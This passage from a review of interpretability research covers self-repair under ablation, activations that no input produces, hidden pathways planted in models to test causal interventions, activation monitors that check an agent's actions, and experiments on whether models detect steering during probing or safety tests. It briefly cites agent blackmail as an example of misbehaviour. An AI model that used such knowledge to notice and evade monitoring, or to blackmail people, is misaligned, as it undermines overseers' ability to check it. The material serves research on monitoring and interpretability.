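Another small model answered correctly without showing readable intermediate steps. In *The Ignition Is Real, and It Lives at the Readout*, Lam-Muir (2026) trained a 30-million-parameter looped model to follow chains of up to ten invented facts. The correct answer reached the top of the model's output ranking on 334 of 340 test problems, but the intermediate results never appeared when Lam-Muir converted the hidden states into tokens with the model's own output layer. This conversion method may be partly responsible. In Sesodia and colleagues' looped models, it revealed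 every hop in only one trained model for each number of rounds, although probes could usually read the hops.

If a model feeds hidden vectors back as inputs, the first thing to check is whether it needs them. In *Are Latent Reasoning Models Easily Interpretable?*, Dilgren and Wiegreffe (2026) studied two such designs, Coconut and CODI, each built on GPT-2 small and on a 1-billion-parameter Llama model. They stopped the models before they had finished their usual six latent steps and checked whether the answer changed.

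On two logic datasets, the models almost always gave the same answer with no latent steps, so the parallel search that earlier research attributed to those steps doesn't explain the models' success. When the researchers trained each model to answer either immediately or after latent reasoning, the advantage of latent reasoning on the logic tasks nearly disappeared, so the earlier gains probably came from training.

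The models did need latent steps for school maths problems, and those steps were often readable. One problem asked how long someone had spent on 3 crosswords at 10 minutes each and 8 sudokus at 5 minutes each. Converted into tokens, the hidden vectors gave 30, then 40, then 70. The researchers found a complete correct solution this way for 65% to 93% of the problems the models answered correctly. Solutions taken from other problems turned up only 2% to 8% of the time, so the matches weren't just chance.

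The higher figures depend on letting the search take numbers from the question. Without those numbers, the rate for three of the four models fell to between 8% and 17%. Finding a solution in the vectors doesn't prove that the model used it, so Dilgren and Wiegreffe changed a number in the question and looked for the matching change in the decoded result. For Coconut on GPT-2 small, they could verify a full solution for 93% of correct answers if each step had to pass at least one of three such tests, and for 67% if each step had to pass all three.

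These latent reasoners are more readable than one might expect, but both designs were trained on written solutions. A model that developed latent reasoning without such examples may be less likely to use steps that correspond to words or familiar arithmetic.

### Computations without a shortcut

Some people doubt that better tools would solve the problem, because the only way to find the result of certain computations may be to carry out every step. Stephen Wolfram named this property **computational irreducibility** in the 1980s. The doubters argue that a complex AI agent in a complex environment is probably irreducible, so the most efficient way to predict what it will do is to run it in that environment.

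A long computation may be reducible to a shorter one. Following the 16-node cycle for 1,000,003 hops ends at the same node as following it for three, because every 16 hops lead back to the start and dividing 1,000,003 by 16 leaves a remainder of 3. Dilgren and Wiegreffe's logic tasks provide an example from trained models, in which the latent steps looked like a search but turned out to be unnecessary.

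In one experiment by Kaissis and colleagues, interpretability led to a shortcut. They trained a looped model to decide whether a string of bits contains an odd number of 1s, with one round per bit. On the alternating string 0101…, the influence scores rose and fell every four rounds, and the hidden state cycled through four clusters. The correct answer also repeats every four bits, since the number of 1s is odd when the string's length leaves a remainder of 2 or 3 after division by 4. The answer for 40 alternating bits therefore follows from the length, without running the model for 40 rounds.

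There is no such rule for 40 random bits, and any method has to look at every bit, because changing one changes the answer. But the computation can still be explained briefly, as "It keeps track of whether the number of 1s so far is odd", and a person can use that description to check each step. For this model, a four-state version based on the alternating strings matched the correct answer on about 93% of random strings, so the explanation was good but incomplete. A person can therefore understand how a computation works even if they can't predict its result without carrying it out.

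Some computations seem to need many steps. When Kaissis and colleagues gave a looped Sudoku model fewer rounds, its accuracy on hard puzzles fell sharply. This shows that the model couldn't finish early, but a different program might solve the same puzzles in fewer steps. Proving that a computation is irreducible requires ruling out every shortcut, and nobody seems to have done this for a trained language model.

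If advanced agents were irreducible, no tool could reliably predict the exact outcome of every run in much less time than the run itself takes. This would be a serious limit, particularly for agents in situations nobody has tested. The limit would also apply to the environment, since predicting an agent's tenth action may require knowing what nine websites will return.

Even if an agent's computation were irreducible, researchers could still explain a run that has already happened. They could record it, replay it from any step and change one thing at a time, as the resampling studies do. They could also guarantee some things whatever the agent computes. For example, an agent with no means of sending email can't blackmail anyone by email. Researchers could also estimate how often something happens, but they would have to run the model many times, and the estimates might not hold in new situations.

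A monitor that reads activations during a run only has to detect a dangerous step in time to stop it, so it doesn't need a shortcut for predicting far in advance. For an agent that can transfer money or delete data, this means checking each action before the software carries it out.

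## How an intervention changes the computation it measures

Ablation and patching alter the model's computation, so their results can be a poor guide to what happens in an ordinary run. Later components may compensate for an ablated one, hiding some of its effect, or a patched activation may trigger computation that no natural input would.

### Self-repair

Suppose an attention head adds 2.0 to the logit of the right answer. This is the head's direct effect, meaning what its output contributes to the logit if everything after it stays the same. Removing the head should lower the logit by 2.0, or by more if later components also rely on it. But when a researcher ablates the head, the logit falls by only 0.7, because later components change their own contributions. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, define the difference as self-repair:

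$$\text{self-repair} = \Delta\text{logit}-\Delta\text{direct effect} = -0.7-(-2.0) = 1.3 .$$

An ablation study would rank this head below one with a direct effect of 1.0 and no self-repair.

Researchers first noticed the problem in GPT-2 small, where "backup" heads copied the right name after the usual name-copying heads were removed. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues then measured it in *The Hydra Effect* (2023), using a language model with 7 billion parameters and 1,209 factual prompts. They replaced the output of one layer at a time with its output on other prompts. In their examples, doing this to one attention layer made a later attention layer contribute more to the answer. Some late MLPs, which normally lower the logit of the model's most likely token, also lowered it less. For layers in the middle of the model, these changes restored about 70% of the lost logit.

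One suspected cause was dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of a network and so rewards redundancy. McGrath and colleagues ruled this out as a general explanation because their model was trained without it. They conjecture that training itself may occasionally break a component, which would also reward redundancy.

Rushing and Nanda removed individual heads instead of whole layers and used ordinary text. They found self-repair in several model families, but it was incomplete and very noisy. For the same head, later components restored almost none of its direct effect on some tokens and more than all of it on others. Multiplying an ablation result by a fixed factor therefore can't correct for self-repair. The amount of self-repair can also change with training. In *Neuroplasticity and Corruption in Model Mechanisms* (2025), self-repair of the name-copying head L9H9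 grew as the model trained further on the IOI task.

Some self-repair comes from layer normalisation, which divides the residual stream by a number $S$ proportional to its length. Removing a head usually makes the stream shorter, so the model divides by a smaller number $S'$ and every remaining contribution grows. If the head's direct effect falls to zero, the logit changes by

$$\Delta\text{logit} = \Big(\frac{S}{S'}-1\Big)\,\text{logit} - \frac{S}{S'}\,\text{direct effect}.$$

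With a logit of 15, a direct effect of 2.0 and $S/S'=1.05$, the logit changes by $0.75-2.1=-1.35$. Normalisation alone has restored 0.65, and no other component has compensated for the head. Rushing and Nanda roughly estimate that normalisation accounts for perhaps 30% of self-repair.

### Backups and counterweights

Leaving normalisation aside, the other 1.3 in the first example could come from a backup component, which contributes only once the head is removed. It could also come from a counterweight, which counteracts the head in every ordinary run and stops when the head is removed.

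| | Head | Later component | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backup, ordinary run | 2.0 | 0 | 2.0 |
| Backup, head removed | 0 | 1.3 | 1.3 |
| Counterweight, ordinary run | 2.0 | −1.3 | 0.7 |
| Counterweight, head removed | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The total falls by 0.7 in both cases. With a backup, ablation understates what the head normally does. With a counterweight, 0.7 really is the head's net effect in the ordinary run, and the direct effect of 2.0 overstates it. (The interaction terms for patched components also account for backup heads.)

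Rushing and Nanda found neurons that help compensate when an attention head is removed. In Llama-7B, the neuron that compensated most for one head made up for at least 10% of the head's direct effect in over 40% of the cases they examined. The neurons involved varied by prompt. In a smaller model, no neuron ranked in the top ten for compensation on more than 16% of tokens.

Rushing and Nanda discuss a speculative explanation for backup heads, in which the residual stream holds a draft of the answer and each layer reduces the remaining error. If the first head able to copy a name is missing, the stream still shows that the name needs copying, and a later head copies it. This idea is supported by the backup heads in GPT-2 small, which started copying names when the researchers gave them the stream that the earlier heads normally read. However, heads that simply attend to the previous token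 don't seem to have any backup, which is evidence against the idea.

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that self-repair is the release of opposition that was there all along. They gave four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters pairs of true and false statements. In each model, one or two neurons carried slightly more than half of the preference for the right verdict. The researchers then set these neurons to a range of values, or doses $\lambda$. At $\lambda=1$ a neuron has its normal value, at $\lambda=-1$ it has its value for the opposite statement, and at $\lambda=0$ it is halfway between. They found that a later component's contribution to the verdict was close to a straight line:

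$$E(\lambda)=\text{own}+\gamma\lambda .$$

The slope $\gamma$ was reliably different from zero in 68 of the 81 components tested. Of these, 52 had negative slopes, which the paper defines as counterweights, and the other 16 reinforced the signal. Lines fitted to three doses also predicted the results at two new doses fairly well. On the IOI task in GPT-2 small, seven of the ten heads that the intervention could affect followed the same rule, all with negative slopes.

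The straight line is good evidence against a backup that switches on suddenly, but it doesn't rule out one that takes over gradually. The counterweight in the table has $\text{own}=0$ and $\gamma=-1.3$, so it contributes −1.3 normally and 0 once the signal is gone. A gradual backup with $\text{own}=1.3$ and $\gamma=-1.3$ has the same slope, but it contributes 0 normally and 1.3 afterwards. The contribution in the ordinary run distinguishes the two, and it was negative in the examples that Ahmad and colleagues feature. They chose the 81 components because these were linked to words for truth and falsehood, so the proportions may not hold elsewhere.

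They also found that normalisation explained at most 4.5% of the response they checked, well below the earlier 30%. The two studies used different interventions and measured different effects, so the figures don't contradict each other.

*When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) reports two kinds of self-repair in Pythia-410M. As ten retrieval heads were removed one at a time, backup heads contributed more and more, while heads that normally suppress copied words did so less and less, until the suppression had almost disappeared. A single explanation for all self-repair therefore seems unlikely.

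### Activations that no input produces

Replacing an activation can also put the network in a state it never reaches on its own. *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) shows how easily this happens. Suppose every natural activation for one class of inputs lies within a distance of 1 from some centre, and coordinates are measured from that centre. Combining the first coordinate of $(1,0)$ with the second coordinate of $(0,1)$ gives $(1,1)$, which is at a distance of $\sqrt2\approx1.41$. No input of that class produces this activation, even though each coordinate is normal by itself. The same problem occurs for some pair of points in almost any shape except a box aligned with the axes.

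They also tested three common methods on real networks: adding the average difference between two classes, substituting a sparse autoencoder's reconstruction, and patching along a learned direction. All three produced activations that differed from natural ones more than natural samples differed from each other.

Such divergence is often **harmless**. If the next step multiplies the activation $h$ by a matrix $W$, and the unnatural part $v$ satisfies $Wv=0$, then

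$$W(h+v)=Wh,$$

and nothing later in the network changes.

Divergence is **pernicious** when it activates a hidden pathway, meaning a part of the network that natural inputs leave inactive. Grant and colleagues give a small example with three units, where a positive total means class A:

$$\begin{aligned}
u_1&=\max(0,\;0.75h_1+0.25h_2+0.5h_4-0.5)\\
u_2&=\max(0,\;h_2-0.5)\\
u_3&=\max(0,\;h_1+h_2-h_3-h_4)
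\end{aligned}$$

The natural activations are $(1,0,1,0)$ and $(0,1,1,0)$ for class A, and $(0,0,1,0)$ and $(0,0,1,1)$ for class B. Class A activates $u_1$ or $u_2$, class B activates nothing, and $u_3$ is zero for all four.

To turn B into A, a researcher adds the average difference between the classes, $(0.5,0.5,0,-0.5)$. The first B activation becomes $(0.5,0.5,1,-0.5)$. Now $u_1$ and $u_2$ are zero, but $u_3=0.5+0.5-1+0.5=0.5$. The network answers "A", as the researcher predicted, but entirely through $u_3$, which plays no part in recognising A.

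Someone who only wants to control the output may not care which unit changed it. But the experiment doesn't show how the network normally recognises class A.

A hidden pathway can also change the answer in some contexts but not others. Grant and colleagues extend the example so that $u_3$ also pushes slightly towards a third answer, C. In most contexts the intervention still gives A, but in some it gives C, even though those contexts would not produce C without the intervention. A researcher who tests only the first kind of context would miss this, and nobody can test every context.

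### The dispute over dormant pathways

The learned directions in these experiments often come from **distributed alignment search** (DAS). It uses gradient descent to find a direction in activation space along which patching the activation changes the output as intended, with the rest of the activation left unchanged. DAS is useful because a single concept may be spread over many neurons. But the search selects for directions that change the output, whether or not the model normally uses them.

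*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) demonstrates the danger with a network that copies its input. The network turns the input $x$ into the hidden activations $(h_1,h_2,h_3)=(x,0,x)$ and outputs $2h_2+h_3=x$. The first unit is disconnected, because the output doesn't depend on it. The second is dormant, because it could affect the output but is always zero, so only the third carries the input through to the output.

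Patching from an input of 5 into an input of 1, along the direction halfway between the first two units, changes the activations from $(1,0,1)$ to $(3,2,1)$. The output becomes $2\times2+1=5$, the same as if we had patched the third unit. The difference between the inputs came from the disconnected unit but affected the output through the dormant unit.

In GPT-2 small, each MLP turns 3,072 neuron activations into 768 numbers, so at least three-quarters of the dimensions in activation space have no effect on the MLP's output. Makelov and colleagues used DAS on the IOI task to find a direction meant to represent which of the two names comes first. They then removed the part of that direction that can't affect the MLP's output, which should change the intervention's effect very little if the direction is genuine.

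| What they patched | Fall in the logit difference |
|---|---|
| Direction in the layer-8 MLP | 46.7% |
| Same direction without the disconnected part | 13.5% |
| The whole MLP activation | −8% |
| Direction in the residual stream | 140.7% |
| Same direction without the disconnected part | 127.5% |

A fall of more than 100% means the model now prefers the wrong name on average. The residual-stream direction passes the test, for which they approximated the disconnected part as the part the name-copying heads don't read. The MLP direction fails, and replacing the whole MLP activation slightly *strengthens* the right answer. In another test, they still found an effective direction after replacing the MLP's weights with random numbers. They expect such directions in any MLP that lies between two components that communicate through the residual stream.

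Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, dispute both the label "illusion" and the evidence for it. The MLP direction changed the model's answer only 4.2% of the time, compared with success rates of around 85% that they had seen on another task, and they interpret this as a failure to find anything. They add that the logit difference can fall by half without changing the answer, for example when the probability of the right name drops from 0.505 to 0.5025. Makelov and colleagues had argued that several components often share one signal, so a single component that shifts the logit difference by nearly half is important even if it rarely changes the answer by itself.

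The factual-recall experiments face a stronger objection, because DAS learned a separate direction for each pair of facts, such as the locations of the Eiffel Tower and the Colosseum, and the researchers tested each direction on the same pair. Wu and colleagues point out that such a direction may simply carry over one memorised answer.

They also argue that the test rejects genuine directions. When they remove the disconnected part of the third unit's direction in the copying network, the patched output falls from 5 to 1.8. But it falls only because they leave the remaining vector shorter than length 1. The patching formula assumes a vector of length 1, and rescaling to that length brings the output back to 5. The dormant-pathway direction also gives 5 after the same treatment. The rescaled test therefore accepts everything in this network, so the example doesn't show whether the test works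 on real models.

The whole-MLP result is harder to dismiss. If the layer normally passed later layers information about which name came first, replacing its entire activation should have carried that information across. The layer may contain two signals that cancel, and patching a single direction may have changed only one of them, but Makelov and colleagues find this implausible as a general explanation. Wu and colleagues regard such directions as part of how the network represents information, and think interpretability methods ought to find them. The two groups agree on the algebra, but measuring how often such patches mislead people requires a model in which the right answer is known.

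### Planting hidden pathways on purpose

Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, made such models by adding hidden pathways to GPT-2 small, Pythia 1.4B and 6.9B, and Qwen2.5-7B. They ran 1,405,500 interventions across 928 configurations. The models had to choose "is" or "are" after phrases like "The keys near the cabinet", or "he" or "she" after "The king from Paris said that".

Each planted unit computes

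$$a=\max(0,\;u\cdot x-b),$$

where $x$ is the input to a later MLP and $u$ is a chosen direction. The threshold $b$ is slightly above the highest value of $u\cdot x$ on any test prompt. If that highest value is 3.0 and the threshold is 3.2, the unit is always off, but an intervention that pushes $u\cdot x$ to 4.0 turns it on. The researchers planted 24 units at a time, in four versions:

- **Silent** pathways use new units that write directly to the output.
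- **Hijack** pathways drive one existing neuron beyond its normal range.
- **Distributed** pathways do the same with 64 neurons.
- **In-range** pathways spread the push over 128 neurons and keep each one within its normal range, so only the combination is unusual.

After every intervention, the researchers switched the planted pathways off and ran the model again. If an intervention had produced the intended answer but the answer changed back with the pathways off, they counted it as a wrong-mechanism success.

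One obvious warning sign is the distance between the replaced activation and the nearest natural ones. Liu and Chen scored each warning sign by the chance that it ranks a wrong-mechanism success above a genuine one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. Two standard distance measures scored between 0.21 and 0.46 on the pronoun task, and neither scored above 0.62 on either task. Wrong-mechanism successes were often closer to natural activations than genuine successes were, plausibly because a small, ordinary-looking change can alter the decision through a planted pathway, while the model's own mechanism often needs a larger change. Distance also can't distinguish harmless divergence from pernicious divergence. Two other, more elaborate measures did better in some settings but were inconsistent.

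Their own test looks at what happens after the intervention:

1. Run the model on natural prompts and record the range of every later MLP neuron, separately for each answer.
2. Carry out the intervention and note which answer the model gives.
3. Repeat the intervention, but force each later neuron to stay within its natural range for that answer.
4. Measure how much of the preference for the answer disappears.

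If $D$ is the logit difference in favour of the model's answer after the intervention and $D_c$ is the same difference with the neurons clamped, then the score, called the Hidden-Pathway Contribution, is

$$\text{HPC}=\frac{\max(0,\;D-D_c)}{\text{typical natural difference}}.$$

For example, if clamping reduces the difference from 5 to 0.5 and a natural run typically has a difference of 3, the score is 1.5. Harmless divergence scores zero because it leaves the later neurons unchanged.

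On silent, hijack and distributed pathways, the clamping test scored 0.82 to 1.00 at picking out wrong-mechanism successes. These scores partly result from how the researchers defined the right answer, which was by switching the pathway off. For a silent pathway, clamping the planted units to their natural value of zero does almost the same thing.

The in-range pathways are the harder test, and clamping scored only 0.39 to 0.70 on them in the three larger models. Clamping can't remove an unusual combination of activations if every neuron in it is within its normal range. Liu and Chen therefore added a step that first moves the later activations towards the patterns in the 30 most similar natural runs. This raised the score to between 0.73 and 0.85 on both Pythia models and on Qwen's "is" or "are" task. The score was still only 0.57 for GPT-2 and 0.48 for Qwen on pronouns.

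Learned interventions were especially likely to use the planted pathways. When the researchers trained DAS on models with silent, hijack or distributed pathways, 81% to 100% of its successes on the pronoun task depended mainly on those pathways. On the task of choosing "is" or "are", the share was at most 7% in GPT-2, which has a strong natural signal for that task, but up to 76% in Qwen. Gradient descent uses whichever route changes the answer most easily, so a high success rate is not evidence that the route is the model's own.

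The next experiment prevented DAS from using the main natural directions, including the one it had found in the unmodified model. If those directions carried the real signal, the search should have failed. On the pronoun task, it still succeeded 8% to 26% of the time when silent, hijack or distributed pathways were present, mostly by using those pathways.

### How often it happens in unmodified models

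Planted pathways show how an intervention can go wrong, but they don't measure how often this happens. Liu and Chen applied standard interventions to unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, and at most 0.8% of the successful interventions scored above 1. A score above 1 means that out-of-range activity supplied more than a typical natural difference. Among successful patches that replaced the whole activation, none scored above 1 in any model.

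Restricted DAS also gave good results in Pythia-6.9B. When the restriction excluded only the strongest natural component and the usual DAS direction, DAS succeeded 2,232 times, and none of those successes scored above 1. This is probably because the genuine signal is spread over more directions than the restriction removed, which fits Wu and colleagues' view of distributed representations.

In Qwen2.5-7B, by contrast, 49 of 154 successes of restricted DAS on the "is" or "are" task scored above 1, as did 47 of 155 when the researchers excluded four components instead of one (about 30% in both cases). All of these cases came from interventions at the final token. The model normally uses the neurons involved, but the interventions drove them outside their usual range. Liu and Chen call these cases candidates, since nobody knows the true mechanism and other components may have reacted to the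 clamping itself.

The low rates apply only to pathways that the test can detect. In models with planted pathways, the same threshold caught 80% to 94% of wrong-mechanism successes through silent, hijack or distributed pathways, but at most 2.6% of those through in-range ones. A rate of 0.8% therefore suggests that neurons rarely leave their normal range, but it is almost no evidence that unusual combinations are rare. The test also doesn't cover attention or any position except the last.

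Liu and Chen's experiment doesn't settle the dispute over MLP directions either, because they replaced activations in the residual stream, where Makelov and colleagues had already argued that patching was safer. Everything that earlier layers write at a given position passes through that stream, so a patch there can't be bypassed at the same position. The disputed directions were inside an MLP, where the normal signal can go around the patch.

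### Repairs

The simplest precaution is to replace a component's activation with one that occurs naturally. Rushing and Nanda advise against setting a component to zero, because this can considerably change the length of the residual stream. In one head, which they chose to illustrate the effect, zero ablation shortened the stream on every token they examined, while substituting activations from other text shortened it on about 91% of them. They also suggest holding normalisation fixed, or patching only the path from one component to another.

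None of these precautions prevents self-repair. McGrath and colleagues got their 70% figure using natural replacements. A replacement that is natural on its own can still be unnatural in combination with the rest of the run, like the point $(1,1)$ outside the circle.

Holding all later components fixed prevents them from compensating, and gives the direct effect of 2.0 in the first example. But it also leaves out any effect the head has through those components. A head that passes information to another head could have a direct effect of zero and still be essential.

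Researchers can instead look for the components that do the repairing. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) measures how much a later head $u$ restores after the removal of a group $S$:

$$\text{repair}(u\mid S)=m(\text{remove }S)-m(\text{remove }S,\text{ freeze }u),$$

where $m$ measures performance. If removing a head lowers the score by 0.7, and freezing a later head at its usual output makes the loss 1.7, the later head restored 1.0. The paper predicts this repair from how much more a head matters after the removal of $S$. The predictions correlated positively with the measured repair in 11 of 12 new cases. But a search based on one removed group can miss a backup that acts only after some other group has gone.

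To reduce divergence when directions are learned, Grant and colleagues added a penalty to the search objective that pulls each patched activation towards the average of natural activations with the same intended meaning. In a 7-billion-parameter language model, this reduced divergence without lowering the success rate. In a small artificial task, it also helped the learned direction work on new classes. However, the penalty does not distinguish harmless from pernicious divergence, and the planted pathways show that an activation can be close to natural ones and still trigger the wrong mechanism.

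Liu and Chen put their penalty on later MLP activations instead, and tested it only on GPT-2. On the pronoun task, the penalty cut the share of DAS successes that depended on planted pathways from nearly all to under 5%, while the overall success rate fell only from 94–98% to 87–89%. When they again barred the search from the main natural directions, the penalty reduced the number of false successes, but 92–100% of the remaining successes still went through the planted pathways.

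## Whether models notice being probed or steered

An intervention may also leave a trace that the model can report or act on. Tools that only read activations leave none, but steering does, because it adds a vector $v$ to the residual stream at some strength $\alpha$:

$$h' = h+\alpha v .$$

How visible the change is depends on how much activations vary anyway. Fonseca Rivera and Africa (2025), in *Steering Awareness*, treat that variation as Gaussian with covariance matrix $\Sigma$. The best possible detector then has a signal-to-noise ratio of

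$$\text{SNR}=\alpha\sqrt{v^\top\Sigma^{-1}v}.$$

Suppose $v$ has length 1, $\alpha$ is 2, and activations normally vary along $v$ with a standard deviation of 0.5, independently of other directions. The ratio is 4, and the detector can sort an even mix of steered and clean runs with about 98% accuracy. If the standard deviation is 2, the ratio is 1 and the accuracy drops to about 69%. Detection is harder for a real model because it isn't given the average activation to expect for the prompt, as this detector is. The model also has to turn the signal into an answer.

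### Concept injection

Lindsey tested whether Claude models can do this with an experiment called concept injection:

1. Record the model's activations just before it replies to "Tell me about bread", and subtract the average for the same request about other words. The result is a vector for "bread".
2. Tell the model that researchers can inject "thoughts" into its activations and that some trials are controls.
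3. Ask whether it detects an injected thought and, if so, what the thought is about. Add the vector while the model reads the question and writes its answer.
4. Repeat without the vector to count false positives.

To succeed, the model had to report an injection before mentioning the concept, and then name the concept. The order mattered because a steered model tends to write about the concept, and could then infer from its own text that something was wrong. In one failed trial, Claude Opus 4.1 denied detecting anything, wrote "amphitheaters" where the word made no sense, and then changed its answer.

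Opus 4.1 succeeded on about 20% of trials at the best layer and strength. Production models gave no false positives in 100 clean trials, which is compatible with a true rate of up to 3%. The model usually failed to detect weak injections. With very strong ones, it wrote about the concept without answering the question, or produced garbled text. Random vectors had to be about four times as strong as the concept vectors to have any effect, and even then Opus 4.1 reported an injection in only 9 of 100 trials.

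The prompt made a big difference. When Lindsey asked only "Are you experiencing anything unusual?", injection raised the share of "yes" answers from 20% to 42%, but just 2 of 50 answers suggested that the model had detected the concept. People who steer a model in a safety test don't normally tell it about the steering, so the 20% detection rate probably overstates how often it would report the steering unprompted.

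Interventions can also distort what a model reports about itself. Lindsey inserted the word "bread" into a reply by Opus 4.1 where it didn't belong. The model called the word an accident when asked about it. When Lindsey also injected the "bread" vector into the activations before that word, the model accepted the word as intended.

### Open models without special training

In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) steered Qwen2.5-Coder-32B while it processed an exchange with fixed wording, then switched the steering off before asking the question. The text was therefore the same with or without steering, and the only traces of the steering were in the cached vectors that attention reads from earlier tokens.

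With a plain question, the average probability of "yes" was 0.3% after an injection and 0.2% without one. Adding a document that explained how a model might access such traces raised these probabilities to 39.9% and 0.8%. A separate test went beyond detection and required the model to pick the injected concept from a list of nine. Under the best prompt, it identified "programming" 99.9% of the time and "death" 89% of the time, but never "cats" or "bread".

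It isn't clear why the document helped. A vaguely worded question with meaningless filler text gave the highest accuracy for this model, 84%, averaged over injected and clean runs. The explanatory document lowered Llama-3.3-70B's accuracy from 75.2% to 37.9%, which is worse than guessing.

Ordinary chat training also seems to affect whether models can detect injections. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) found that before chat training, Gemma 3 27B said "yes" about 40% of the time whether or not there was an injection. OLMo-3.1-32B could first tell injection from no injection after training on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. Chat training may also suppress reports. Removing the direction associated with refusals from the chat version of Gemma raised detection from 10.8% to 63.8% and false positives from 0% to 7.3%.

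In other tests, models' answers gave no sign that they had noticed a change. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* tested eight open models with 0.5 to 15 billion parameters. Across 11,216 pairs of altered and unaltered runs, the models' answers distinguished the two with a score of 0.5007, where 0.5 is chance. A linear probe on the activations did detect the change, with 95.8% accuracy in one model and 75.0% in another. In Qwen2.5-7B, the yes-or-no answer never changed, but the model reported lower confidence after an intervention.

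*All Quiet on the Neural Front* (2026) likewise found that models did not report injected pain states, except in one condition where a Llama model detected something. Differences in the studies' models, prompts or interventions could explain the mixed results. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues found another clue when they converted their Qwen model's hidden states into tokens. The probability of "yes" came close to 100% a few layers before the output, then dropped sharply in the last two or three layers.

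### Training a model to detect steering

Fonseca Rivera and Africa fine-tuned seven models to report when a concept had been injected and to name it. They trained the models on 500 concepts and tested them on 121 others. Before training, the models detected between 0% and 8.1% of injections.

| Model | Detected before training | Detected after training | Named after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 7.9% | 95.5% | 71.2% |
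| Gemma 2 9B | 0.0% | 90.8% | 78.2% |
| Llama 3 70B | 1.7% | 86.9% | 68.5% |
| Llama 3 8B | 8.1% | 43.3% | 29.1% |

None of the trained models gave a false positive on clean inputs. So fairly small models contain the information needed to report steering, and training can teach them to use it in their answers.

The trained ability is narrow. Researchers can compute a vector for the same concept in several ways, and Gemma rarely detected vectors from other methods unless they pointed in roughly the same direction as the training vectors. The detection rate was at least 64% for vectors with a cosine similarity of about 0.7 or more, and at most 9% for those below 0.3. It was zero for random directions, which the model had learned to ignore. A model trained this way could therefore miss steering that uses a different kind of vector.

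Training also damaged Gemma's other abilities. Its score on school maths problems fell from 82.8% to 13.0%. Scaling the weight changes down to 90% of their size kept detection intact but raised the maths score only to 33.2%.

### A general push towards "yes"

An injection might make "yes" more likely, whatever the question. *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)* (Hahami, Sinha and Jain, 2026) tested this on Llama-3.1-8B by measuring how far steering raised the logit of "Yes" relative to "No", both for a question about injected thoughts and for questions such as whether humans can breathe underwater. Over 40 combinations of layer and strength, the two shifts were almost identical, with a correlation of 0.999, so the yes-or-no test gave no evidence that this model detected the injections.

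Lindsey had checked for this bias and found that injection didn't make Opus 4.1 answer "yes" to unrelated questions. But that check could miss a bias if the model is very sure of the right answer. Suppose steering adds 3 to the logit difference on every question. If the difference starts at −2, the probability of "yes" rises from 12% to 73%. If it starts at −10, the probability rises from 0.005% to 0.09%, which is too small a change to see by counting answers. For a control question to be good, the model has to be about as unsure of its answer as it is when asked about injection.

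Pearson-Vogel and colleagues included such questions. Their main result, a rise from 0.8% to 39.9%, is a shift of about 4.4 logits, which would move an evenly balanced question from 50% to about 99%. Their ambiguous questions, such as whether pineapple belongs on pizza, moved by at most 8 percentage points. A uniform shift therefore seems unlikely to explain the main result, unless the model already strongly favored one answer on most of those questions. However, questions that the model often gets wrong moved by up to 25.8 points, and under some prompts they moved more than the question about injection. Some of the effect could occur because injection disrupts answers that were already unreliable.

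*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* tests whether Gemma's reports of injected concepts come from a single direction in activation space that pushes it towards "yes". If so, the opposite direction should push it towards "no". The researchers took pairs of concepts that Gemma usually detected and steered along the difference between them in each direction. In 23.3% of pairs, both directions led Gemma to report an injection.

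Asking *where* the injection happened avoids the problem, because a push towards "yes" doesn't favour any position. Hahami and colleagues injected a vector into one of several sentences and asked the model which one. At the best layer and strength, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model picked the right sentence out of five about 88% of the time. In a ten-sentence version, its average score over all settings was only 16.8%, against 10% for guessing. Training on this task raised the average score of a 1-billion-parameter model from 9.6% to 60.6%.

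Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection*, kept the text fixed, injected a vector at one of ten words or nowhere, and scored only the first token of the answer. Averaged over six ways of labelling the positions, three untrained models found the right one 44% to 66% of the time. These figures cover concepts the researchers had selected because the models located them well. The false positive rate also depended heavily on the labels. When the labels were digits in shuffled order, Llama-3.1-8B reported an injection in about 87% of runs that had none.

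### Altered text and altered activations

Even a correct answer about position might only mean that something in the context stood out. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, point out that Lindsey's experiment had only clean and steered trials. In these, "my activations were altered" and "something is unusual" are always true or false together, so accuracy can't show which one the model's answers are based on.

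Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen3-32B reproduced Lindsey's pattern, detecting a fair number of injections with few false positives. The researchers then added trials in which the prompt told the model that it was obsessed with a concept, without changing the activations. Both models labelled many of these trials as injections. When the models had to choose between altered text, altered activations and no intervention, Llama was near chance and mostly chose altered activations, while Qwen mostly chose no intervention. Gemma 3 27B also failed.

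This is a serious problem for any claim that these models recognise steering in particular. The implications for Claude, which Singh and colleagues could not test, are less clear. In another of Lindsey's experiments, Claude models could copy out a sentence while reporting a concept injected over the same words. This is evidence that they can keep an injected concept separate from the text, but the experiment didn't include a prompt designed to cause a similar disturbance.

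Naming the concept correctly isn't decisive evidence either. *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (2026) argues that models detect an anomaly without knowing what it is, and that steering then makes them likely to say the injected word. When the researchers stopped steering before the model responded, correct naming dropped sharply. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues did find correct naming after steering stopped, but their model chose the concept from a list, which may be easier.

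### Controls that could settle it

| Other explanation for a correct report | Control |
|---|---|
| The model always says "yes" | Clean runs with the same questions |
| Steering favours "yes" in general | Equally uncertain unrelated questions, or questions about position |
| The model infers the injection from its own output | Fixed text, with only the first token of the answer scored |
| Any disruption of the same size would do | Random vectors that change the output as much as the concept vector does |
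| The visible text gives it away | A second copy of the model that sees only the text |
| The model reacts to anything unusual | Prompts that cause a similar disturbance without an injection |

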